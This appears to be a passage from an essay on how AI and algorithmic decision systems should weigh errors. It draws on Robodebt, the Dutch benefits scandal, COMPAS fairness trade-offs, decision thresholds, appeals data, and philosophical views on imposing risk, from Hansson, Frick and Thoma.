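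The investigators' cases may have differed from the rest, so the table doesn't show how many errors the investigators prevented. But 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud, and it suggests that adding a person to the process doesn't reliably stop a shared mistake.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, machine learning helped decide whom officials investigated, but the officials themselves demanded repayment, under a harsh rule. The tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and officials examined those with the highest scores. They then often made parents repay all of their benefit because of a minor irregularity. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, having promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. That December the Dutch data protection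 authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

### Correcting a fault everywhere

Using one system for every case spreads a mistake, but it also makes the mistake easier to correct. Australia could make one decision to cancel all the debts based on averaging, and Michigan could list every case that its computer had decided. If thousands of clerks had each made their own mistakes, investigators would have had to reopen the files one by one. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that an auditor may detect and remove discrimination more easily when one algorithm produces all the outcomes.

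This advantage can save many lives when a fault does its harm gradually. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI tools with hidden faults that kill one patient a year at each hospital, investigators need three similar deaths to recognise a fault, and correcting it takes a month. If the tools all have different faults, each hospital needs three years to notice its own, and about 3,080 patients die in total. If the hospitals share one model and pool their reports, the third death comes after about a day, and about 83 more patients die while the developer corrects the model, for a total of about 86.

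The shared model is therefore much safer against slow faults, as long as hospitals report deaths to one place and somebody acts on the reports. Those responsible don't always act. Australia's Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

None of this helps against a fault that kills 10,000 patients before anyone can react. A developer can make some of these faults less deadly by releasing each update to a few hospitals first. If an update kills ten patients at each hospital as soon as it is installed, and only ten hospitals have it, 100 people die instead of 10,000. Some faults stay hidden until a new drug or an unusual epidemic triggers them everywhere at once, so hospitals also need a backup that works differently from the model, such as the simple program that refuses any dose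 above a fixed maximum.

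## Errors that wrong people without killing them

The limits on individual and societal risk count deaths, and so does the value of preventing a fatality. By those measures, a benefits system that falsely accuses 400,000 people of fraud without killing anyone is safe.

A regulator could instead add up what the victims lose in money, liberty and health, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *A Matter of Principle* (1985) that such a sum leaves out the injustice. If two prisoners serve the same sentence in identical cells and one of them is innocent, both suffer what Dworkin calls bare harm, such as the loss of liberty. The innocent prisoner also suffers an injustice, which Dworkin calls moral harm, even if nobody ever discovers the mistake.

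Bare harm and moral harm can differ greatly in size. If a community executes a sick old man whom it wrongly believes guilty of treason, the bare harm may be small but the moral harm very great. An agency that accuses a woman of fraud and apologises a week later may cost her no money, but it has still treated an honest person as a cheat. Some people doubt that an injustice makes its victim worse off if the victim never learns of it. They can still accept Dworkin's argument by agreeing that the injustice makes the outcome worse.

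Dworkin thought courts could accept some risk of injustice, as people do for modest gains whenever they sign a contract or trust a friend. Courts need not use juries of 25, for example, even though they might be slightly more accurate than juries of 12. He held that convicting an innocent person by mistake is less bad than doing so deliberately if the government set its procedures openly in advance and they exposed every citizen to about the same risk. An agency can't use this defense if it knows that most of its software's false accusations are against one group.

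Some harms are hard to quantify. *Wrongful Imprisonment and Coerced Moral Degradation* draws on interviews with 15 exonerated men, who had to pretend to be worse people to survive in prison, and at times became worse.

### Money, health and severity classes

The harm equation still needs a unit, and money, the obvious candidate, measures some harms poorly. If a welfare agency wrongly refuses a family £500 a month for four months, the family loses £2,000. At £2 million per death, 1,000 such refusals count as much as one death. But losing £2,000 matters far more to a family without savings than to a rich one, and the agency could reduce the measured harm to zero by repaying the money later, even if the family had lost its home in the meantime.

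Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction. Suppose a wrongful detention lasts six months and reduces the detainee's health by 40 per cent during that time. The detainee loses 0.2 quality-adjusted years. Someone who dies with 40 healthy years ahead loses 40, so by this measure 200 such detentions are as bad as one death. The measure includes distress that a measure of financial loss would miss, but it gives the same result for an innocent prisoner and a guilty one if their health suffers equally.

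Severity classes, which aviation regulators use, avoid converting every harm into one unit. A benefits agency might adopt a scheme like this one (the limits are invented):

| Severity | Example | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A payment arrives a week late | 1 in 100 decisions |
| Major | A family wrongly loses a month's benefit | 1 in 1,000 decisions |
| Severe | The agency falsely accuses someone of fraud | 1 in 100,000 decisions |
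| Extreme | Someone wrongly loses their liberty or their children | The system may not decide alone |

Under this scheme, a false accusation can rank as worse than a lost payment even though it costs the victim less money, so moral harm can count. But the scheme still implies an exchange rate between the two. An agency that allows 100 wrongful refusals for every false accusation is treating the accusation as roughly 100 times worse, and it should be able to defend that number.

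Surveys are unlikely to establish how many unnecessary interventions are as bad as one failure to intervene. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes a study of physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary, while the median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. The two ratios differ by a factor of almost 1,000. In other studies, people compared a stay in a psychiatric hospital with an attack by a man with a knife, and their answers varied so much that an average would have been misleading. Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus.

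### How sure a system must be before it acts

The chosen exchange rate determines how sure a system must be before it acts. Let q be the probability that a person committed fraud, C1 the harm of accusing an innocent person, and C2 the harm of letting a guilty person go.

expected cost of accusing = (1 − q) × C1

expected cost of not accusing = q × C2

Accusing is better when (1 − q) × C1 is less than q × C2, which is the same as

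q > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. The survey on restraints leads to very different thresholds:

| Cost of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly not acting | Act only if the probability of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| One-seventh (median doctor) | 12.5 per cent |
| Equal | 50 per cent |
| 10 times | 91 per cent |
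| 141 times (median former patient) | 99.3 per cent |

John Kaplan applied this formula to criminal trials in the 1960s. Critics replied that he had left out the value of correct verdicts. The formula still works if C1 is the difference in value between convicting an innocent person and acquitting one, and C2 is the difference in value between acquitting a guilty person and convicting one. In an example that Jellema takes from the legal scholar Erik Lillquist, a false conviction scores −10, a false acquittal −1, a correct conviction 1 and a correct acquittal 0. C1 is then 10 and C2 is 2, which lowers the threshold to 83 per cent. Other reasonable scores put the threshold between 55 and 95 per cent, even if a false conviction remains ten times as bad as a false acquittal.

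Jellema also works out a threshold for locking up repeat violent offenders for up to two years to prevent another crime. He first assumes that failing to detain a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one, which gives a threshold of about 10 per cent. He finds that far too low, so he revises his assumptions about how bad the mistakes are until the threshold is about 50 per cent. He defends this as reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method in which people adjust their principles and judgements until the two agree. The final figure rests largely on his sense of what is reasonable, but others can at least see which assumptions they would have to dispute.

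An autonomous system can usually refer a case to a person instead of making an accusation or closing the case itself. Suppose a false accusation costs £10,000, a missed fraud costs £1,000, and an investigator who is always right costs £100 per case. If q is the probability of fraud, the software should make an accusation by itself only if (1 − q) × £10,000 is less than £100, so q must be above 99 per cent. It should close a case by itself if q is below 10 per cent, and refer everything in between. A cheap and reliable check therefore raises the threshold for accusing someone without review from 91 to 99 per cent. Referral is worth less if investigators often err, as Michigan's did, and the software should then refer a narrower range of cases.

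The calculation also depends on the software's probabilities being accurate. An agency that treats a false accusation as ten times as bad as missing a guilty person will accuse someone when the software reports a 95 per cent probability of guilt. If only 70 per cent of the people given that score are guilty, the expected harm of accusing them is about four times that of leaving them alone.

Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite many studies in which laypeople and lawyers differed widely in how they understood "reasonable doubt", so two defendants with the same evidence against them can get different verdicts. Software can apply one threshold to everyone, which is an advantage if the threshold is good.

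### Blackstone's ratio

The ten-to-one weighting comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The 91 per cent threshold follows from reading his remark as a comparison of how bad the two errors are. Many people have instead read it as a target ratio of ten false acquittals for every false conviction.

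A court can't achieve that target just by applying the threshold. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a 91 per cent threshold can lead to any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell who they are. Imagine two courts that each try 1,000 people and convict anyone who is more than 91 per cent likely to be guilty:

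| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants 95 per cent likely to be guilty (convicted) | 900 | 100 |
| Other defendants (acquitted) | 100, each 10 per cent likely to be guilty | 900, each 50 per cent likely to be guilty |
| Innocent people convicted | 45 | 5 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 10 | 450 |
| Guilty people acquitted for each innocent person convicted | 0.2 | 90 |

To reach a ratio of ten, Court A would have to acquit about 303 of the people it considers 95 per cent likely to be guilty. That would free 288 guilty people and spare 15 innocent ones, or about 19 guilty for each innocent, a worse exchange than the one Blackstone endorsed. DeKay concludes that the mistake is to aim for a particular ratio, not to use a threshold.

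A target ratio would be even less suitable for software. If a regulator required ten missed frauds for every false accusation, a developer could comply by making the software miss more fraud.

*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) proposes comparing the risk that a court will falsely convict an innocent person of a serious crime with the risk that someone whom a court falsely acquitted will make that person a victim. This comparison is closer to HSE's limits on individual risk, and a developer who improved it by missing more criminals would also expose more people to them. The averages can still hide large differences, since innocent people are probably more likely to face a false charge if they live where the police make many arrests.

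### Why error rates can't be equal in every sense

A regulator might respond to such differences by requiring equal error rates for every group. But there are several error rates, and they usually can't all be equal at once. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, American software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the software's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

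Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, because an identity links the error rates of any system that sorts people in two:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
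- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk rating.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but get a high-risk rating anyway, out of everyone who doesn't reoffend.

Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
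| Reoffenders rated high-risk (80 per cent) | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| High-risk people who don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |

People rated high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the software catches the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk in group A as in the other group. When the first two measures are equal, people who will not reoffend can face the same risk of a high rating in both groups only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the software never gives a false high-risk rating.

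Chouldechova's data covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the reoffending rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. If positive predictive value and the false-negative rate were equal across the two groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises earlier results on other conflicts between definitions of fairness. When base rates differ, no two of these three common criteria are compatible: equal shares of each group rated high-risk, equal error rates, and scores that correspond to the same probability in each group.

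An agency can equalise some error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but the result may be perverse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false-positive rate to 26.9 per cent, the same as the first group's. The software then accuses more innocent people in the second group and no fewer in the first. By the cost formula, a threshold of 0.30 implies that a false accusation is less than half as bad as a miss, and few people would accept that weighting for only one group.

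Greater accuracy is a better remedy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) treats unfairness as a matter of degree. For scores that are accurate on average across the whole population, it takes a weighted sum of three differences between groups: in the true risk of people with the same score, in the average score of people who reoffend, and in the average score of people who don't. This sum equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are represented among reoffenders and others. In the example above, group A makes up 71 per cent of reoffenders and 38 per cent of the rest, so the multiplier is 0.33. Halving the mean squared error halves the sum. However, differences in opposite directions can cancel out, so a small sum doesn't guarantee that each difference is small.

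These results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive value can both hold if people change their behaviour in response to the rule. This might apply to tax fraud, which people choose to commit, but not to a disease. Recorded base rates may also be wrong. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so part of a recorded difference in reoffending may reflect a difference in policing.

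The rates can't all be equal, so a regulator has to decide which one matters most. For punishments and accusations, it should probably be the false-positive rate, because that is the risk to an innocent person. Setting a maximum false-positive rate for every group would protect innocent people better than requiring equal rates, which an agency could achieve by treating everyone worse. If the maximum were 5 per cent, group B would already comply. To meet that limit for group A and still catch 80 per cent of the group's reoffenders, the software would need 94 per cent of its high-risk ratings there to be correct, instead of 80 per cent.

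### When people dispute the right answer

Unlike whether someone reoffended, whether a system made an error may not be a question of fact, even in forensic science. *Informing the Daubert 'Known Error Rate' Criterion for DNA Evidence* (2023) reports that many commentators want to count it as an error when DNA software gives some support to the claim that an innocent person left a sample. Scientists tend to see this as what to expect from any method that can't separate people perfectly. An estimate of the risk of a false accusation should include these results, whatever their cause.

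For other decisions, regulators have to choose what counts as correct. They can compare each decision with a rule, the outcome of a later appeal, or a panel's verdict.

Congress has set a 6 per cent threshold for payment errors in SNAP, the United States' food-aid programme. In the 2025 fiscal year, states made errors worth 10.62 per cent of benefits, or $10.1 billion, according to the Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). States at or above the threshold will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027.

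The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so giving one family $100 too much counts the same as giving another $100 too little. It also leaves out families whom a state wrongly turned away, because it covers only households that received benefits. Brookings, a research institute, reports that six states and Washington, D.C. will pay no penalty in the 2028 fiscal year because their error rates are above 13.32 per cent. A state with a rate of 13 per cent could therefore save money by making more mistakes. And if a rule is itself wrong, as Robodebt's was, software that follows it perfectly will still have an error rate of zero.

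Appeals can correct for a bad rule if the people who hear them have the power to depart from it. American health insurers often require approval before a patient can have treatment. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers in three markets:

| Market | Standard requests refused in 2025 | Appealed refusals overturned |
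|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for older people) | 12 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Medicaid managed care (people on low incomes) | 14 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Federal insurance marketplace | 18 per cent | 43 per cent |

KFF, a health policy research organisation, notes that a successful appeal doesn't prove that the insurer made a mistake, since the original request may have lacked a document. But some refusals clearly were mistakes. The AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* reports that a government inspector found that insurers overturned 95 per cent of appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities. The inspector took this as a sign that some patients had gone without necessary care.

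The larger problem is that few people appeal. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients and doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals that year and won fully or partly in 80.7 per cent of those cases. The share of all refusals that were wrong could therefore be about 9 per cent, if every unappealed refusal was correct, or about 81 per cent, if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. In Michigan, the agency reversed most of the computer's fraud findings that nobody had appealed, which suggests that the lack of an appeal is weak evidence that a decision was correct. Appeals also reveal only wrongful refusals, because patients have no reason to appeal a wrongful approval.

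A panel can judge cases that no rule covers, but its verdict depends partly on its procedure. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people everyday dilemmas from an online forum and asked for each verdict twice. When participants learned nothing about other people's views in between, they changed their verdict or became less confident 5.3 per cent of the time. When they saw how divided the forum's users were, but none of their arguments, they did so 15.9 per cent of the time. A panel whose members see each other's votes may therefore reach a different verdict from one whose members vote in secret.

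### How far models and people agree on moral questions

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models 500 short moral questions, such as whether an excuse was reasonable. Three leading models from late 2025 matched the majority of human annotators 88 to 89 per cent of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other about as often, in 88 per cent of cases, but this comparison slightly favours the models. With three annotators and two possible answers, 88 per cent agreement between pairs means that each annotator sided with the majority about 94 per cent of the time. That figure includes the annotator's own vote in the majority.

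The models often gave different reasons from people. When two human annotators chose the moral principles that made an act wrong, their choices overlapped by 0.42 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. The overlap was 0.35 between models and people, but 0.69 between models. A model that condemns a broken promise only because it is disrespectful may misjudge a case where somebody breaks a promise politely. The models also agreed with each other's verdicts more often than people did, so a panel of models would be a poor substitute for a human one.

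Models agree with people less often on messier questions. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models matched one human vote on 62 to 88 per cent of 100 everyday dilemmas. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of people who judged an action acceptable with the share of model answers that did, across 1,618 real dilemmas. The shares were close when nearly everyone agreed. When people were evenly split, the gap was about 34 percentage points for the GPT models, which often gave the same answer repeatedly, usually "acceptable". These models are now old, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. Larger models shared people's average preferences but applied them almost without exception, and their answers varied with the language of the question.

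Models may also misjudge people's motives, which often decide whether an overpayment counts as fraud. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), five models judged people who had disclosed something or kept silent. The models' character ratings followed a pattern close to that of human ratings, but they rated the motives over a point more altruistic than humans did on a six-point scale. A test that compared only the verdicts would have missed this difference.

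A single error rate conceals most of these differences. If 60 per cent of people would refuse a certain kind of claim and 40 per cent would pay it, a model that always refuses has an error rate of zero when measured against the majority view, yet 40 per cent of people think every one of its decisions is wrong. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes between a norm that a system has not yet learned and a situation in which no agreed norm exists. More training data can help with the first problem, but the second requires people to agree on a norm before errors can be measured.

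In the meantime, the cost formula suggests that a system should refuse a claim only if the probability that refusal is right is at least 91 per cent, assuming a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad as a wrongful payment. If only 60 per cent of an informed panel would refuse the claim, it is hard to justify treating that probability as much higher than 60 per cent, so the system should pay the claim or pass it to a person. To apply this rule, the operator would have to ask people how they would decide, because a model can answer the same way every time even when people are divided.

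## The ethics of imposing a risk on others

For every person an AI system harms, many others face the same risk but are not harmed. Philosophers of risk ask what gives anyone the right to expose people to that risk, and whether a low probability of harm is enough to justify it.

One simple view is that a risk below some threshold wrongs nobody. Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that people who believe in rights think stealing even a penny violates them, so they can't easily explain why a small chance of death does not. But if every risk violated a right, nobody could drive without violating other people's rights.

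An imaginary taxi service shows where the main positions differ. A company brings driverless taxis to a city of a million people. The 200,000 who use them save £500 a year each, at no extra risk to themselves. The other 800,000 never use them, and the extra traffic kills two of these people a year on average. Each non-user's annual risk of being killed by the extra traffic is therefore 1 in 400,000, which is 40 times lower than HSE's limit for the public.

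### Adding up benefits and harms

Cost-benefit analysis favours the taxis. Riders save £100 million a year, and the two deaths, valued at £2 million each, count as £4 million. The result would be the same whoever got the money and whoever ran the risk.

The main argument for choosing the option with the fewest expected deaths is that it saves the most lives in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many accidents, actual deaths will be close to the expected number, so a compulsory rule will save about 100 people a year. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people has half the expected deaths of a 1 in 10 chance of killing one, but someone who chooses between them only once can't rely on the average.

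Hansson also thinks fairness can outweigh minimising total expected deaths. Suppose gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The only available repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending him would result in 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas in ten, but Hansson holds that a rational person may refuse to send him. Nine extra expected deaths is a lot to accept for treating one man fairly, and many people would send him. The choice is much easier if he volunteers, so consent matters as well as the expected death toll.

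### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and looks for the conditions that override it. He tries five rules in turn:

1. The risk must bring a greater benefit to somebody. This allows the taxis and ignores who pays for them.
2. The risk must bring a greater benefit to the person exposed. This forbids the taxis and nearly all other traffic, since most strangers' journeys do nothing for the people they pass.
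3. People may also exchange the same risk, so one person may drive past another who is free to do the same.
4. People may exchange different risks. Someone may live near a factory whose product she never buys, and buy things from a factory near somebody else's home.
5. The whole system of exchanges must also give everyone a fair share of the advantages. Without this condition, a lower class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than outside society.

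Under the fifth rule, the taxi company can't justify the deaths by pointing to its riders' savings. But a levy of £20 per rider would raise £4 million a year. If the city spent that money on crossings that saved the lives of three people who never ride, non-riders would be safer with the taxis than without them, and each rider would still save £480.

The rule's weakness is that nobody knows how much to include in the system. A welfare agency could tell a woman whom its software falsely accused of fraud that she also benefits from public hospitals. Hansson calls the rule preliminary. One way to tighten it is to count only the benefits people would lose if nobody could impose that kind of risk. The hospitals would still exist without the software, so they wouldn't count.

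### Prospects beforehand or harm afterwards

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a policy is right only if it can be justified to each person individually, so many small benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's much greater loss. They disagree about whether to measure the loss from a risky policy before or after chance determines who is harmed.

Johann Frick assesses a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. The first saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and otherwise fails. The third cures 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 whom doctors can already identify. Frick prefers the second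 vaccine to the first because it gives every child better prospects. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, compared with 8 for the first. The third leads to about as many deaths as the second, but Frick ranks it last because the 1,000 identified children have no chance of survival.

By this reasoning, it is acceptable to let the taxis run. If a death is valued at £2 million, a 1 in 400,000 risk of death is valued at £5 a year, while a ban would cost each rider £500.

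Rüger objects that Frick's verdict can depend on what the decision-maker knows. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is too thin to stop a bullet. A decision-maker must choose whether he shoots at the thin box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, slightly disfiguring everyone in them. If the decision-maker can see who is in the thin box, that hostage should be saved under Frick's theory. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects when the villain shoots at the thin box (an expected value of 9.62 rather than 9.52, if disfigurement lowers the value of a life from 10 to 9.5), so under the theory the hostage in the thin box may be left to die.

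This is a serious problem for AI because operators partly control what they know. The prescribing system that harms only patients with a certain kidney condition seems to put every patient at the same small risk until its operator discovers the pattern. The kidney patients then have a much stronger complaint, so an operator could avoid facing that complaint by never looking for the pattern. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would take more effort than anyone could reasonably expect, which rules out the excuse for an operator that can easily search its own records.

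Frick's theory also strongly favours identifiable victims. Suppose a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on cutting the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 to 1 per cent. The second option saves two lives on average, but Frick would rescue Jones, because nobody else faces certain death. With 1,000 other miners, the second option would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that other principles must then supplement contractualism.

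Other contractualists measure the harm to whoever ends up worst off. They would ban the taxis, because somebody will almost certainly die within a few years and no rider loses anything comparable by paying £500 more. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) defends this approach with the example of ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten will be injured. Society could pay all ten million people $0.50 beforehand, or pay each injured person $500,000. Either scheme costs about $5 million and is worth the same to each person in advance, so a contractualist who considers only prospects has no reason to prefer the second. Endörfer calls it callous to tell a man who has lost an arm that the 50 cents already compensated him.

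On Endörfer's view, full compensation removes the victim's objection, so flights may continue if $500,000 makes up for the injury. But nothing makes up for a death, and he accepts that a deadly activity may then have to stop unless it prevents more deaths than it causes, as ambulances do when they run red lights. Applied consistently, this would also rule out most human taxis and much other traffic. That goes too far, but he is right about compensation, and a service that saves its riders £100 million can afford to support the families of the two people it kills.

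| Position | What it compares | Verdict on the taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | £100 million in savings with £4 million for two deaths | Allow |
| Hansson's fifth rule | Each person's risk with his or her share of the benefits | Allow only if people who never ride also gain |
| Prospects beforehand | A £5 loss for each person exposed with a £500 loss for each rider | Allow |
| Harm afterwards | One person's death with a £500 loss for each rider | Forbid |

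Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes a compromise that counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they live under. Bognar's *Trading off Lives and Livelihoods* argues against using contractualism when governments weigh lives against economic costs in a health emergency. The dispute matters less if driverless taxis also make the streets safer for people who never ride in them, as Waymo's figures for pedestrians suggest its cars do. The taxis could then be acceptable under all four positions, unless the remaining deaths fell on a new group, as Koopman fears.

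### Who runs the risk and who gains

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, begins by asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it. One person can have all three roles or only one:

| Person exposed | Benefit | Say in the decision | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger | The journey | Chooses to fly | Stay at home or take a train |
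| Neighbour of a chemical plant | Perhaps a job or a product | Can object before planners approve the plant | Move house |
| Patient of a prescribing system | Treatment | Can refuse, if the clinic asks | See a human doctor, if there is one |
| Claimant judged by welfare software | Perhaps a faster payment | None | Give up the claim |

A regulator can't wait for everyone to consent to a risk because, as Hansson points out, each resident could then veto every car in town. Consent still helps to justify a risk when the person gains from it and could easily have declined, as an airline passenger could. Applying for benefits isn't consent in this sense, because the alternative is to go without an income. An error rate that is tolerable for an airline may therefore be too high for a welfare agency, even if their errors do equal harm.

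Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) describe a further danger for people like the claimant. Someone who depends on other people's decisions about an AI system, and has no say in them, is at risk of domination. A low error rate does not remove this danger, because the agency could change the software at any time without asking anyone.

The agency can at least share the benefits. Suppose it saves £10 million a year by replacing clerks with software that wrongly refuses £2,000 each to 1,000 more families than the clerks did. The families lose £2 million and the agency keeps all the savings. If it found the families, repaid them and added £1,000 each for the trouble, it would still save £7 million.

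### The moral proxy problem

People can also disagree about how cautious a machine should be on their behalf. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks whom the machine stands in for when it decides. It may be the user or whoever would otherwise have made that one decision, or it may be a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of such decisions at once. She calls this the moral proxy problem and shows that the answer can change what the machine should do.

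In Thoma's first example, a rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. A risk-neutral machine chooses the second, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

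In Thoma's second example, a driverless car approaches a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing two people in a car coming up behind. Its own passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes has fewer expected deaths (0.002 against 0.003), but she expects many drivers to stay in their lane to rule out killing two people.

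From the designer's position, both choices look different:

| Decisions | Cautious option | Risk-neutral option |
|---|---|---|
| One rescue | 1 person saved | 50 per cent chance of saving 3 |
| 100 rescues | 100 people saved | 150 saved on average, with a chance of less than 0.5 per cent of saving fewer than 100 |
| One lane decision | 0.3 per cent chance of killing 1 | 0.1 per cent chance of killing 2 |
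| 100,000 lane decisions | 300 deaths on average | 200 deaths on average, with a chance of about 0.7 per cent of more than 250 |

A designer who insisted on caution would almost certainly cause more deaths overall. But each user faces a choice between caution and risk at most once, so the lower average death toll is no comfort to a user whose car takes a risk that turns out badly.

Thoma gives several reasons for a self-driving car to follow its user's attitude to risk. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so a company or government should perhaps not impose one attitude on everyone. Users are also closer to the harm, since they may see the crash and have to live with the memory. And it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet. Designers could let users adjust the car's settings or, if they don't know what users want, adopt the most cautious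 attitude that is still reasonable.

On the other side, designers do make all the decisions at once, and caution in the lane example leads to 100 more deaths. Luck also largely determines which user's car meets the stumbling pedestrian, which is a reason to hold the company responsible. The drawback is that companies and governments gain control over choices that people used to make for themselves. Thoma concludes that responsibility is harder to share than many writers assume, because a designer and a user can each object to being held responsible for a choice that is justified only from the other's position.

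Whether a system follows its user's attitude to risk should probably depend largely on who bears the risk. In the lane example, an adjustable setting would let the passenger decide which strangers to endanger, and she has no special claim to make that decision. The designer should therefore minimise expected deaths. A patient may prefer a drug that is certain to bring some relief over one that may cure her or do nothing. She is risking only her own health, so a prescribing system should follow her preference.

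The user's caution may also be less common than Thoma expects. Someone who stays in lane must think that killing two people is more than three times as bad as killing one. That requires an exponent of about 1.6 for aversion to multiple fatalities, whereas surveys imply 0.84 to 1.07.

The designer has a different reason to be careful. Thoma's figures are right only if the cases are independent and the machine's probabilities are correct. If the software in every car underestimates the danger of changing lanes by half, 100,000 lane changes will kill 400 people instead of 200, and staying in lane would have been better. A small advantage also takes many cases to show. Thoma notes that a risk-neutral rescue centre would gamble even if the chance of saving three people were 34 per cent. After 100 rescues, there would still be a 46 per cent chance that it had saved fewer people than the cautious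 centre, and it would need about 27,000 rescues to be 99 per cent sure of doing better.

### Refusing to delegate at any error rate

Some people think that a machine should never make certain decisions, however rarely it errs. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a group that campaigns for robot arms control, proposes the rule that "machines shall not decide to kill" and appeals to the abhorrence that almost everyone feels at the idea of them doing so. The Red Cross (ICRC) raises a more practical concern in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), warning that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know whom or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. Tight limits on where and when an army may use the weapons could partly meet that concern, but only a human decision could satisfy ICRAC's rule.

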